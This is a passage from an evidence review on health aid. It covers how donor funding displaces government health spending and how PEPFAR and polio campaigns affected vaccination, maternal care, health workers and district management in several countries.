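Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, re-examined the question with data from 105 countries for 2005 to 2019. They used a technique similar to Lu's but limited the number of predictors. A 1% increase in health aid given through the government was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending the following year, both measured relative to the size of the economy.

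To compare that percentage with the earlier results, it has to be converted into cents displaced per dollar of aid. On average, governments in the sample spent 2.2% of national income on health from their own revenue and received 0.36% in health aid through the public sector. At those averages, the finding amounts to about 16 cents of displacement per dollar, or about 52 cents if the effect is carried forward into later budgets, as in Lu's higher figures. Both conversions are rough because countries differ greatly in how much aid they receive.

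| Study | Countries and years | Fall in government's own health spending per dollar of health aid |
|---|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues | Low-income countries | $0.14 |
| Lu and colleagues, immediate | 111 countries, 1995–2006 | $0.43 to $0.46 |
| Lu and colleagues, longer run | 111 countries, 1995–2006 | $1.01 to $1.14 |
| Federspiel and Borghi, immediate | 105 countries, 2005–2019 | about $0.16 (converted) |
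| Federspiel and Borghi, longer run | 105 countries, 2005–2019 | about $0.52 (converted) |

The new estimates are roughly a third to a half the size of Lu's. The result was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. It held when Federspiel and Borghi used different control variables, but disappeared when they measured aid and spending per person. They advise caution, but note that most studies in a large literature find an effect in the same direction.

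Aid through charities and private organisations had no detectable effect on government spending. This agrees with several earlier studies that found aid displaced government spending only when it passed through the government, but does not support Lu's finding that aid to charities made governments spend more. Federspiel and Borghi warn donors against concluding that they should bypass governments, since doing so can duplicate work and undermine a country's own health plans.

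They also found that patients paid slightly less out of their own pockets when health aid rose. By the same rough conversion, a dollar of aid given through the government saved households about 14 cents in the first year. But when governments had to pay more to foreign creditors, households covered a slightly larger share of health costs and governments a slightly smaller one. A finance ministry may therefore be limiting the health budget for reasons unrelated to aid.

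Alraeesi, Alsawalqa and Khan (2026), in *Public financing, external assistance and household health payments*, studied what households paid for health care in 173 countries from 2000 to 2023. When ten percentage points of a country's health spending shifted from private to external sources, out-of-pocket spending per person was 14.7% lower three years later. They did not measure whether aid displaced government money, but they found that conventional models, which compare countries with one another, overstated the effects on households by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. The same correction may not apply to the displacement studies, which already use changes within countries to some extent, but the finding is a reason not to rely on any single cross-country estimate.

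### What predicts displacement?

Governments probably cut some of their own health spending when donors fund a programme, and the amount probably varies by programme. Batniji and Bendavid's distinction between aid that duplicates existing spending and aid that extends it may explain why. If a donor pays for measles vaccine that a ministry already buys, the ministry can stop buying it without anyone missing a vaccination. If the donor instead pays to vaccinate districts the ministry never reached, the ministry has no spending there to cut. Batniji and Bendavid propose this as a hypothesis that researchers could test with records of individual aid projects.

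HIV treatment in the early 2000s mostly added to what governments already did, because few poor countries were buying antiretroviral drugs on any scale. Batniji and Bendavid cite a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand which suggests that governments there increased their own HIV spending as donors increased theirs. Lu's data are less clear. The immediate estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, where HIV aid was concentrated, was $0.26 to $0.34, somewhat lower than for all countries, but the difference is within the margin of error. Health's share of government budgets also fell most in parts of Africa with the largest HIV epidemics and the most aid.

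Lu and colleagues suggest that some health ministries had too few managers to expand their work quickly and could not use all the money available, so governments may have spent their own money elsewhere. They recommend that donors invest in ministries' capacity to use money, and that donors and governments agree on targets for health's share of the national budget before the aid arrives.

Extending a programme protects money for the target disease better than it protects money for general care. If Rwanda's government spent more on HIV because donors did, it may have taken the extra money from ordinary clinics. A donor that requires a government to match its contribution for one disease could stop the government from cutting its own spending on that disease, but increase the loss to other services. A spending target for the whole health budget would at least make such a loss harder to hide.

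## Did HIV programmes harm or help other health services?

Researchers have also studied what happened to patients by counting vaccinations, births in clinics and deaths, usually comparing places that had a lot of HIV money with places that had little. Budgets alone don't show this, because a health ministry could lose money and still vaccinate as many children as before, or lose midwives while its budget stayed the same.

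### The decline that came before the money

Care for mothers and children got worse in much of eastern and southern Africa as AIDS spread. In Malawi, the share of mothers who reported a blood test during antenatal care fell from 54% in 1995 to 20% in 2005. In Zambia, the share of births with a trained attendant fell from 51% in 1988 to 37% in 2002. *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson, 2009) looked for the cause in 41 household surveys from 14 countries, in which mothers reported on births between 1988 and 2005.

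The latest survey in each country also tested people for HIV, so Case and Paxson knew how common the virus had become in each of 119 regions. They assumed that it had spread at a steady rate since 1980, and compared each region with its own past. Where prevalence rose by ten percentage points, the share of births with a trained attendant fell by 14 points, after allowing for changes common to all regions. Children became almost 30 points less likely to receive the polio vaccine, the measles vaccine or DPT (the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus). Regions with little HIV had small declines or none. Case and Paxson found the same general pattern without assuming a steady spread.

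Mothers with HIV were slightly more likely than other mothers to have antenatal care and to give birth in a clinic, and families in the worst-affected regions owned no fewer assets than before. But women who reached a clinic were getting fewer checks, even cheap ones such as weighing. Case and Paxson concluded that the services themselves had probably deteriorated, either because trained staff had become scarcer or because clinics had moved staff and supplies to AIDS patients.

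This finding reflects the epidemic's burden much more than the effect of HIV programmes. High-HIV and low-HIV regions began to diverge in the mid-1990s, but aid for AIDS grew little until 2000, and only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking antiretroviral drugs in 2003. The finding still matters for every later study, because donors sent most money to places where care was already declining. An HIV programme that had no effect on other care would therefore look harmful if the decline simply continued, or helpful if the epidemic eased and clinics recovered by themselves.

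### Fewer vaccinations and slower progress for newborns

The evidence of harm comes mostly from PEPFAR's early years in sub-Saharan Africa. *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different…* (Grépin, 2012) examines HIV aid and other health services there from 2003 to 2010. In some countries, HIV aid crowded out childhood vaccination, especially where health workers were scarcest. But it may have improved some maternal services, such as blood testing in pregnancy.

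The vaccination result fits the idea that programmes do the most damage where staff are scarce. Some of the extra blood tests were probably the HIV programmes' own work rather than a spillover, because these programmes aim to test pregnant women so that mothers with HIV can take drugs that protect their babies.

Gaumer and colleagues cite a study that reached a different conclusion about vaccination in the same region. In 46 African countries from 1995 to 2010, three of four vaccination measures were better where PEPFAR was present, but the study found no significant improvement in infant or child deaths.

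*Aid Externalities* (Lee and Izama, 2015) used difference-in-differences to test whether PEPFAR had damaged African health systems more broadly, and found evidence that it had. The study covered 37 countries and had a low risk of bias, according to a review by Chagoma, Sweeney and colleagues (2025), *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*. The harm was small. PEPFAR slowed the fall in newborn deaths by 0.6%, so deaths were still falling each year, but slightly more slowly than they would have without it.

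The review's wording could mean either 0.6% of the rate of progress or 0.6 percentage points a year. If newborn mortality would otherwise have fallen by 2% a year, 0.6% of that progress would be negligible, but 0.6 percentage points would be almost a third of it. In a country where 35 of every 1,000 babies die in their first month, even the larger effect would mean only about one extra death per 1,000 after six years.

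### What happened inside clinics

National averages can hide what happens at individual clinics when they start offering HIV treatment. *A Controlled Study of Funding for Human Immunodeficiency Virus/Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (Shepard, Zeng and colleagues, 2012) used records from 2002 to 2007 to compare 25 rural health centres in Rwanda that started antiretroviral treatment in those years with 25 that had no HIV services. The centres in each pair had the same kind of owner, the same payment scheme and a similar level of local income.

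After treatment began, seven of nine other services did better in the HIV centres than in their partner centres, even though the HIV centres had 22% fewer staff for other care than expected from the comparison. Only one result, a 10.5% gain in doses of the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, came close to statistical significance.

Shepard and colleagues calculate that a result this lopsided would occur by chance only 8% of the time. But their calculation treats the nine services as independent, and four of them are childhood vaccines, which the same nurses often give to the same children. The real probability is therefore higher than 8%. The sample was also too small to detect moderate harm. Hospital admissions were about 24% lower than expected in the HIV centres, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

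*Integrating HIV clinical services into primary health care in Rwanda* (2009) compared clinics before and after they introduced HIV care. It found no decline in reproductive care, children's services or ordinary treatment, and an increase in some preventive services. Hospital admissions fell at clinics that provided antiretroviral drugs, perhaps because the drugs kept people well enough to stay out of hospital.

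Fan, Silverman and Glassman (2012), in *Does HIV/AIDS Funding Undermine Health Systems?*, objected that HIV services had not been assigned to centres at random, even though Shepard's team had picked its HIV centres at random from those available. Officials might have favoured centres with better doctors, stronger leaders or political connections. The HIV centres were already larger in 2002–2003, averaging 13.7 staff for other care, compared with 9.5 at the comparison centres. Comparing growth allows for this difference in size, but not for the possibility that the HIV centres were better managed.

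Rwanda was also expanding health insurance and paying some health centres for results. These payments were associated with 11.4% more doses of DPT vaccine, a clearer effect than any Shepard and colleagues found for HIV care. Countries without such reforms might not do as well when they receive HIV funding.

Findings from Kampala, Uganda's capital, were similar, however. *The effects of an HIV project on HIV and non-HIV services* followed local government clinics there and found that an HIV project was associated with more tuberculosis care, more vaccination and more malaria treatment for children, with no apparent harm to any service.

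*PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (Kruk, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2012), the largest of the clinic studies, covered births in 257 facilities in eight African countries from 2007 to 2011. Facilities with more patients on antiretroviral drugs, and those with HIV-related investments such as an on-site laboratory, had more births to women without HIV. The average facility treated 330 HIV patients and delivered slightly under 200 babies of uninfected women each quarter, according to *HIV/AIDS Programs Linked to Uptick in Babies Born in Africa*, a press release from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health.

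Kruk suggested that visible improvements might attract mothers, or that satisfied HIV patients might recommend the clinic to friends. Women may therefore have switched from other clinics, in which case the total number of safe births might not have changed. All 257 facilities had PEPFAR support through a Columbia University programme, so Kruk and colleagues could compare more HIV investment with less, but not with none. The researchers also worked at Columbia, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run PEPFAR, paid for the study. These ties are a reason to want independent researchers to confirm the result, though they don't make it wrong.

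### Did fewer adults die?

Eran Bendavid, one of the researchers who questioned the displacement estimates, led a 2012 study of adult deaths in Africa. He and his colleagues compared nine "focus countries", which PEPFAR had chosen for intensive support, with 18 others, using surveys in which people reported whether their brothers and sisters were still alive. In 2003 about 8.3 of every 1,000 adults died in the focus countries and 8.5 in the others. By 2008 the rates were 4.1 and 6.9.

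*The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. After adjustment, PEPFAR reduced an adult's odds of dying in a given year by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 28%). Average HIV aid per country rose from $7.3 million in 1998 to $240.5 million in 2008 in the focus countries, and from $2 million to $24.6 million in the other countries.

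Hein and colleagues also examined why an earlier study, *Is there an association between PEPFAR funding and improvement in national health indicators* (Duber, Coates and colleagues, 2010), had found almost no effect. That study compared 14 national statistics in 2000 and 2006. Only the change in newborns' protection against tetanus differed significantly between focus countries and others. When Hein's team applied Bendavid's method to those years, the estimated reduction in the odds of death was 13%, nearly the same as before, but no longer statistically significant. The shorter period had fewer deaths to analyse, so some early findings of "no effect" may reflect too little data, although Hein's team also suspected problems with the national statistics.

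Adult deaths are poor evidence about spillovers, because HIV drugs are meant to prevent deaths among people with HIV. Bendavid's data could not separate HIV deaths from others. Gaumer and colleagues report that total deaths fell by more than the number of HIV deaths PEPFAR prevented, but the difference was not statistically significant. If real, it would mean PEPFAR also saved people without HIV. The study does make it unlikely that damage to other services killed as many adults as HIV treatment saved.

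### The largest estimates of benefit

Gaumer and colleagues compared PEPFAR countries with others up to 2018 and found the broadest gains for mothers and children. Using their main adjusted model, they estimate that PEPFAR led to about 27 fewer deaths before age five per 1,000 births and 101 fewer maternal deaths per 100,000 births. Vaccination coverage was 8.8 percentage points higher for DPT and 6.9 points higher for measles. In a second model that accounted for the year each country joined, the gains were smaller but still substantial: 21 fewer child deaths, 60 fewer maternal deaths and 7.3 points more DPT coverage. They found no negative spillovers in any of the seven outcomes they studied.

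HIV treatment explains little of the fall in child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. HIV caused 5.1% of about 4 million child deaths there in 2003, and 1.6% of 2.8 million in 2018. The fall in HIV deaths therefore accounts for only about 160,000 of the 1.2 million drop in annual child deaths, or roughly an eighth.

The results by level of PEPFAR funding are harder to explain. Gaumer and colleagues split the 90 PEPFAR countries into three equal groups by aid received per person.

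| Estimated effect of PEPFAR (main adjusted model) | Most aid | Medium aid | Least aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | −40.2 | −21.8 | −21.2 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | −135.7 | −100.0 | −68.9 |
| DPT coverage (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.6 | +10.1 |
| Measles coverage (percentage points) | +7.0 | +5.1 | +8.5 |
| Anaemia in women (percentage points) | −2.2 | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.3 (not significant) |

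Vaccination rose most in the countries that received the least PEPFAR aid. If the aid had caused the rise, the countries with the most aid should have gained the most. The countries with the least aid also appear to have avoided 21 child deaths per 1,000 births, as many as countries with considerably more aid. *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* reports that PEPFAR concentrated its spending on about 30 high-need countries, and it is hard to see how small sums elsewhere could have had such large effects. Something else was probably improving health in all three groups of countries. Reductions in deaths and anaemia match the amount of aid more closely, but the countries with the most aid also had the highest death rates, and so had the most room to improve.

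Kates and colleagues extended the analysis to 2022. They estimated a larger reduction in child mortality, of 30 deaths per 1,000 births, or 38% of the 2004 level. They also estimated reductions of 29% in maternal mortality and 23% in deaths at all ages. The COVID-19 pandemic set back both groups of countries. Several researchers worked on both studies, which used the same countries and method, so the update does not independently confirm the earlier results.

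The child mortality estimate is probably too large. Deaths before the age of five in PEPFAR countries fell from about 115 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 79 in 2004, when PEPFAR began, and about 40 in 2022. If PEPFAR prevented 30 deaths per 1,000 births, the rate without it would have been about 70 in 2022. Child mortality would have fallen by only 9 per 1,000 between 2004 and 2022, after falling by 36 between 1990 and 2004.

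In the comparison countries, the rate fell by only 27 per 1,000 from 1990 to 2022, so PEPFAR countries had begun catching up before PEPFAR existed. Over those 32 years, the rate fell by similar percentages in both groups, about 65% in PEPFAR countries and 60% in the others. The model used by Kates and colleagues could reflect little of this history, because its pre-PEPFAR period began only in 2002.

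Gaumer's team had data back to 1990, and their main model passed its test for parallel trends, though such tests can miss real differences. In the second model, maternal mortality failed the test, and child mortality passed only for the countries that received the most aid and those that planned most intensively with American officials. Since the pattern also held for percentage changes, PEPFAR probably had some benefit, but much of the estimated reduction of 27 or 30 deaths per 1,000 would probably have happened anyway.

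### Why do Lee and Izama disagree with Gaumer?

Lee and Izama found that PEPFAR slightly harmed newborns, while Gaumer and colleagues found large gains for children and mothers. The two teams studied different years, countries and outcomes, and used different comparisons.

Lee and Izama's data apparently cover 2003 to 2009, when PEPFAR was quickly setting up separate HIV services. Congress did not add a section on strengthening health systems to PEPFAR's law until July 2008, according to *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact* by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Gaumer's data run for another nine years, long enough for new nurses to qualify and for other patients to use new laboratories. A programme that did harm early and good later could produce both results.

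But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Kates and colleagues found the largest gains in the earliest years, with more than half of their estimated reduction in child mortality appearing by 2008. If PEPFAR was straining other services then, the strain did not show up in deaths among children under five.

The choice of comparison countries matters more. Lee and Izama compared African countries with one another. Gaumer's comparison group came from low- and middle-income countries around the world, where children were already much less likely to die before PEPFAR. African countries are better matches for one another because they shared many of the same diseases and the same growth in malaria control. A general improvement in African child health would largely cancel out in Lee and Izama's comparison, but could look like a benefit of PEPFAR in Gaumer's.

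The African comparison is also imperfect because countries outside PEPFAR's focus group received HIV aid too, as Bendavid's figures show, so they cannot fully represent what would have happened without it. If the smaller HIV programmes in those countries also strained or helped other health services, a comparison within Africa would understate the harm or benefit.

Newborn deaths and child deaths also depend on different services. A baby's survival in the first month depends heavily on skilled care at birth, which needs midwives and nurses on duty day and night. Survival after that depends more on vaccines, mosquito nets and treatment for diarrhoea and pneumonia, which less specialised workers can often provide. A programme that hired away midwives but improved supply chains could therefore slow progress for newborns while helping older children. Gaumer and colleagues cite a Kenyan study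 in which PEPFAR funding was associated with fewer infant deaths, but not with any change in deaths in the first month.

Lee and Izama's numbers for newborns are also compatible with Gaumer and colleagues' numbers for children overall. Deaths in the first month are part of mortality before the age of five, so one extra newborn death per 1,000 would not be visible in a total that had fallen by 20.

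The amount of funding does not help to reconcile Grépin's and Gaumer's findings. In Gaumer's data, the countries with the most aid had the largest falls in child and maternal deaths, when they should have done worst if heavy HIV spending overwhelms a health system. Grépin's results suggest that the number of available health workers may matter more than the amount of aid, but Gaumer's team did not group countries by their number of health workers.

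The differences in outcomes and comparison countries are the most convincing explanations. A direct test would be to run Gaumer's model on newborn deaths, using only African countries, first up to 2009 and then up to 2018. If the harm appeared in the early years and then vanished, timing would be the explanation. If it persisted, it would be a serious possibility that HIV programmes helped most children but made birth slightly more dangerous.

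### How a recent review weighs the evidence

In December 2025, Chagoma and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of health aid and concluded that it generally improves health modestly. Of the 48 studies that compared countries, 32 found benefits, eight had mixed results, seven found no effect and one found harm. The reviewers rated 22 of the 61 studies as high quality, including Lee and Izama's, and most of the 22 also found benefits. They describe Lee and Izama's result as a small harm in the text but as no overall effect on newborn deaths in a table summarising the better studies, which shows that they considered the effect close to zero.

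The review mainly covers whether aid improves health, not how it affects other services. Aid that pays for HIV drugs can reduce deaths even if it damages other care, so a majority of positive studies does not show that aid helps other services. The reviewers treat Lee and Izama's finding as a warning about the side effects of targeted aid, and don't use the other studies to dismiss it. Their search ended in March 2022, so they did not consider Gaumer's study. They add that journals may be more likely to publish positive results.

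Some of the studies they cover suggest that the effect of aid depends on how it reaches a country. In one, HIV aid reduced child deaths when it went through government systems but not when it bypassed them. Yet a study of 58 countries found that aid through charities reduced infant deaths while aid from governments did not. In another, infant mortality fell by 5.8% to 8.1% where donors coordinated their aid behind a single national health plan. Lu and colleagues found displacement when aid went through governments, so a finance ministry could spend less of its own money on health while the aid that remained did more good.

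Other aid programmes could explain some of the gains that researchers attribute to PEPFAR. According to *Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS*, many of the countries that received the most from the Global Fund also received the most from PEPFAR. American malaria aid also expanded in Africa in the same period. In a study of 19 countries that received this aid, annual child deaths fell from 28.9 to 24.3 per 1,000 children, and PEPFAR had no significant effect of its own. Gaumer and colleagues adjusted for other donors' health spending in 2004, but not for its growth afterwards.

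Planning could matter as much as money. An earlier KFF analysis, *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact*, found that deaths from all causes fell by 25.7% in countries that prepared detailed annual plans with American officials and by 16.6% in other PEPFAR countries. KFF could not tell whether the difference came from more money, better planning or both. Governments that can produce such plans may also run their other services well, which could explain part of the difference.

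Most of these studies measure the health of mothers and children, because household surveys have asked about it for decades. In Chagoma's review, 64 of the 117 health outcomes concern mothers, newborns or children, and only four of those are deaths in the first month of life. Mothers and children also have the most contact with HIV programmes, because clinics test pregnant women and treat their babies. Patients who need surgery, psychiatric care or diabetes treatment have less contact with them, and researchers know much less about whether their care got better or worse.

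## What did targeted programmes do to health workers, local managers and routine vaccination?

Vaccination and birth statistics show how much care people received, but not who provided it, so researchers have also followed doctors from job to job, interviewed local managers and watched polio campaigns from inside clinics. Their findings help explain why similar programmes strained some health services and strengthened others.

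### Doctors who left public clinics

*Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique* (Sherr, Mussa and colleagues, 2012) is the most careful measurement of internal brain drain. It traced 723 Mozambican doctors, nearly all those who qualified between 1980 and 2006, to find where each worked in 2008 and again 26 months later, in 2010. Of the 574 doctors in the public sector in 2008, 36 (6.3%) had left for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) by 2010. Only seven had gone to work abroad.

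By 2010, 113 of the doctors were working in Mozambique outside the public sector, and 66 of them had employers that relied mainly on PEPFAR money, up from 34 of 74 in 2008. The health service could not easily replace many of the 113, since about 36% had held senior public posts, such as provincial director or chief medical officer. Among doctors who qualified before 2003, those with public health training were 3.6 times as likely as clinical specialists to have left the public sector.

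Sherr and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many doctors would have left anyway. Low public salaries were one reason to leave. But the timing suggests that HIV money also played a part, because targeted funding in Mozambique rose from $75 million in 2003 to $300 million in 2008, and most of it went through NGOs. Doctors who join NGOs may still support public services, but Sherr and colleagues reply that the public sector keeps losing experienced managers and has to promote junior ones, often after leaving the post empty for a while.

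Virtually all the government managers interviewed in Mozambique for *Vertical funding, non-governmental organizations, and health system strengthening* also considered the loss of staff the greatest problem with targeted funding. Pay was a large part of why staff left. In Burundi in 2009, NGOs with Global Fund money paid two to three times the public-sector wage, according to *Analysis of human resources for health strategies and policies in 5 countries*.

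### Ethiopia and Malawi hired new workers

Ethiopia's public sector lost doctors much faster than Mozambique's, yet other services improved. *Rapid Scale-Up of Antiretroviral Treatment in Ethiopia* (Assefa, Jerene and colleagues, 2009) reports that the number of doctors in public service fell from 1,613 in 2003 to 1,037 in 2007, while the number in private practice and NGOs rose from 419 to 769. Programme managers said many doctors had joined AIDS organisations, but Assefa and colleagues could not count them. The public sector lost 576 doctors while NGOs and private practice gained only 350, so some of the loss must have had other causes, such as emigration, or come from errors in the records.

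Over the same four years, Ethiopia gained 520 health officers, who have less training than doctors but can diagnose and treat common illnesses. It also trained 17,653 health extension workers to provide basic care in villages. The share of children who received three doses of DPT vaccine rose from 50% to 73%, and the share of pregnant women who had antenatal care rose from 27% to 52%. Health officers took over much of the tuberculosis work that doctors had traditionally done. The number of cases they found held steady, and the treatment success rate rose from 81% to 85%.

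Some of a doctor's work is harder to hand over. Maternal deaths in Ethiopia remained very high, at 673 per 100,000 births. Assefa and colleagues thought this was partly because access to emergency obstetric care was poor and the number of doctors in general services was shrinking.

Rasschaert, Pirard and colleagues (2011), in *Positive spill-over effects of ART scale up on wider health systems development*, examined how HIV money helped pay for a larger health workforce in Ethiopia and Malawi. Malawi began an emergency staffing programme in 2004, with money from the British government and the Global Fund's HIV grants. The programme raised salaries, expanded training and brought in doctors from abroad. In both countries, most of the new workers were community health workers.

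| Health workers per 100,000 people | Malawi, 2004 | Malawi, 2009 | Ethiopia, 2002 | Ethiopia, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Nurses | 25 | 37 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Community health workers | 41 | 80 | 4.2 | 41 |
| All health workers | 87 | 144 | 30.7 | 92.7 |

Both countries also moved tasks to less specialised staff, a practice known as task shifting. Nurses began to start patients on HIV drugs, and community workers looked for patients who had missed appointments. Many of these community workers also gave vaccinations, tuberculosis treatment and family planning advice. Rasschaert and colleagues cite a study in Rwanda in which task shifting reduced the demand on doctors' time by 76%. In Malawi, the share of health facilities that offered vaccination and family planning rose from 9% in 2004 to 74% in 2010. But only 13% of facilities had enough staff in 2009,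 up from 4%.

HIV money may have contributed less to this than Rasschaert and colleagues say. They had no comparison countries, and one of them worked for the Global Fund and another for Ethiopia's health ministry. Ethiopia launched its village health workers in 2003 as part of a general plan for primary care and added HIV duties the following year, so the government might have hired many of them without HIV grants. Rasschaert and colleagues also report that child deaths in Ethiopia fell from 204 to 101 per 1,000 births between 2005 and 2009, which looks doubtful because Assefa and colleagues give 204 as the rate for 1990.

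The staffing figures are still good evidence that a country can lose doctors to HIV programmes and maintain basic care. Governments can train village health workers much faster than doctors, so within a few years they could add staff for vaccination and antenatal checks, but not staff able to perform caesarean sections.

### What district managers gained and lost

Most district health managers in Uganda thought PEPFAR had helped. For *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR's Influence on the Health System*, Lohman, Hagopian and colleagues (2016) sent interviewers to all 112 districts in late 2011. The interviewers asked each district health officer, or a colleague if the officer was away, how PEPFAR had affected seven management functions related to non-HIV care.

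| Function | Improved | No effect | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the organisations involved in health | 92% | 4% | 2% |
| Managing medical supplies and equipment | 89% | 6% | 2% |
| Managing information | 84% | 6% | 3% |
| Planning | 83% | 7% | 4% |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 81% | 6% | 11% |
| Managing staff | 79% | 4% | 11% |
| Raising money | 46% | 29% | 22% |

The interviewers also asked every official for both good and bad effects, whatever their overall verdict, and officials listed the same functions under both. On monitoring, 59 officials said HIV programmes had included other services in their checks, while 37 said too much money and attention went to monitoring HIV. When an HIV organisation paid for a car and a team to visit clinics, district staff could inspect other services on the same trip, but they had to spend time on paperwork with no other use if the organisation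 wanted its own separate report.

The effects on planning were also mixed. Thirty-three officials said HIV programmes paid for planning meetings, but 34 complained that the programmes did not share their own plans with the district. On staffing, 50 said HIV programmes had hired and paid extra people to work in the district office, and 45 said they had lost staff to NGOs. The effect seems to have depended largely on whether a programme worked through the district's own arrangements or set up parallel ones.

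Raising money was the clear exception to the favourable verdict. Officials found few grants for anything except HIV, and 21 said that other people wrongly believed the health sector had enough money. One said this belief made it hard for central and local government to allocate more. HIV funding could plausibly have displaced other health funding locally in this way, although Uganda's own health budget doubled in cash terms, from $129 million in 2005 to $259 million in 2010. Some districts also stopped applying for other money because they expected HIV organisations to provide it.

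The officials had reasons to answer favourably. They knew PEPFAR had paid for the study, and some had probably received allowances for attending its training. Half had worked in their district for less than about four and a half years, so could not compare 2011 with 2005 from their own experience there. Their opinions also fit poorly with some of the facts they reported. Although 89% thought the management of medical supplies had improved, the share of districts with a drug inspector fell from 75% to 60%.

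The same research project separately analysed clinic records and found no meaningful change in other services. That could still count as a success, because the number of Ugandans on HIV treatment quadrupled over the same period and clinics had to absorb the extra patients. But the finding means the interviews are better evidence of how PEPFAR affected managers' work than of whether patients received more care.

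### How polio campaigns interrupt or assist ordinary vaccination

Trained workers inject most childhood vaccines, usually at a clinic or on a set day in a village. Polio campaigns send teams from house to house to give oral drops to every young child, regardless of past vaccinations. Volunteers can do much of this work, but the campaigns also use nurses, village health workers and their supervisors, who then have less time for their normal jobs. In return, a clinic may gain a refrigerator, a better map of its area or a list of children who have missed other vaccines.

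The time frontline workers spent on polio campaigns varied widely across the eight districts that Closser and colleagues observed for *The Impact of Polio Eradication on Routine Immunization and Primary Health Care* (2012). They spent about 77 days a year on campaigns in Purba Champaran, in the Indian state of Bihar, 55 in a part of Karachi, 32 in Kumbotso, Nigeria, and three to five in Rubavu, Rwanda.

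The polio programme also paid staff who helped with other services, but far fewer than the government workers who spent time on polio. In Nepal, 74 WHO and UNICEF staff gave some support to routine vaccination and primary care, while more than 92,000 government workers spent time on polio. Even if each government worker had given only one day a year, their total time would have been about five times what the 74 staff could have given by working full time on other services. The team concluded that polio work reduced the time available for other care in all eight districts.

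Some clinics kept seeing patients even when campaigns took up staff time. In Purba Champaran, which had the heaviest burden, managers reassigned staff carefully, kept every clinic open and rescheduled village vaccination sessions. A health centre in Rubavu tested 376 people for HIV on the second day of a polio campaign. In Karachi, staff at three small clinics said they cancelled routine vaccination during campaigns, and only one had a plan to make up for it. Clinics in Kumbotso often interrupted services to some extent.

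In Rautahat, Nepal, some small health posts lacked staff on campaign Sundays, but they were often unreliable on other days too, so the researchers could not blame every closure on polio campaigns. During campaigns, workers at least came in to collect vaccine and could then answer their phones.

### Did routine vaccination rise or fall?

Overall, *The impact of polio eradication on routine immunization and primary health care* (Closser, Cox and colleagues, 2014) found no convincing evidence of widespread effects, good or bad, on vaccination or maternal care. It did find local benefits, especially in disease surveillance and vaccine refrigeration, where policymakers had made an effort to create them. Interrupted services and public dissatisfaction appeared mainly in districts with many campaigns a year.

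The statistics could have missed a real effect. Vaccination coverage around the world rose after polio campaigns began, but it was already rising. In Nepal, DPT coverage improved faster where there were up to two campaigns a year, with no further gain beyond that. In Pakistan, the team ran 75 analyses and found 18 statistically significant results, more than twice as many as chance would produce, but they pointed in inconsistent directions. The Gates Foundation, a major funder of polio eradication, commissioned the research, which makes the finding of no clear benefit more believable.

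Studies of single regions report more encouraging results, but their comparisons are weaker. *Performance and determinants of routine immunization coverage* (Weiss, Choudhary and Solomon, 2013) examined parts of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, where a group of charities paid local people to promote polio vaccination. Each of these mobilisers looked after about 500 households, kept track of all childhood vaccines, and gave mothers an invitation the day before each routine vaccination session.

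Coverage with three doses of DPT in these areas rose from 71% in 2008 to 81% in 2011. In the state as a whole it rose from 39% in 2007–08 to 56% in 2010–11. The project areas gained 7 points less, but they had less room to improve. The share of children who missed the third dose fell by about 35% in the project areas and 28% across the state, which suggests that the project areas did slightly better. The surveys used different methods, and the whole state was running intensive polio campaigns, so neither comparison shows what would have happened without the campaigns.

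Weiss and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that polio work disrupted routine vaccination, though they grant that coverage might have risen faster without it. Two of the three researchers worked for the polio project, and its coordinators carried out the 2011 survey. The researchers also found that children whose mothers knew the mobiliser's role were about 12 percentage points more likely to have had three doses, although these mothers may already have been keener on vaccination.

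Adding other vaccines to a campaign may achieve little, as a polio outbreak in the Somali region of Ethiopia shows. *Effects of polio eradication activities on routine immunization* (Tafesse, Tekle and colleagues, 2017) reviews 15 rounds of polio vaccination there between June 2013 and June 2015. From May 2014, vaccinators referred children who had missed other vaccines to temporary posts nearby. In the June 2014 round, teams gave polio drops to about 914,000 children, and 1,512 received measles vaccine, about one for every 600 given the drops.

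The number of children who received measles vaccine fell from 8,089 in the first of these combined rounds to 570 in the last. The teams may have run out of children who had missed the vaccine, or they may have made less effort. Tafesse and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody had set a target. Routine coverage in the region followed no consistent pattern. The researchers, from WHO and the health ministry, reported benefits for training and planning but accepted that the effect on coverage was unimpressive.

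Results were also mixed in ten countries where polio staff deliberately tried to support routine vaccination. In *Experiences and Lessons From Polio Eradication Applied to Immunization*, van den Ent, Mallya and colleagues (2017) report that coverage with three doses of DPT rose in six of them between 2013 and 2015. It stayed the same in Pakistan and Somalia and fell by more than ten percentage points in Angola and South Sudan. The researchers came from agencies that run or fund polio work, including WHO, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation. They do not attribute the gains to polio staff alone and acknowledge that an intense focus on polio has sometimes undermined routine vaccination.

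### Nigeria's polio centre and Ebola

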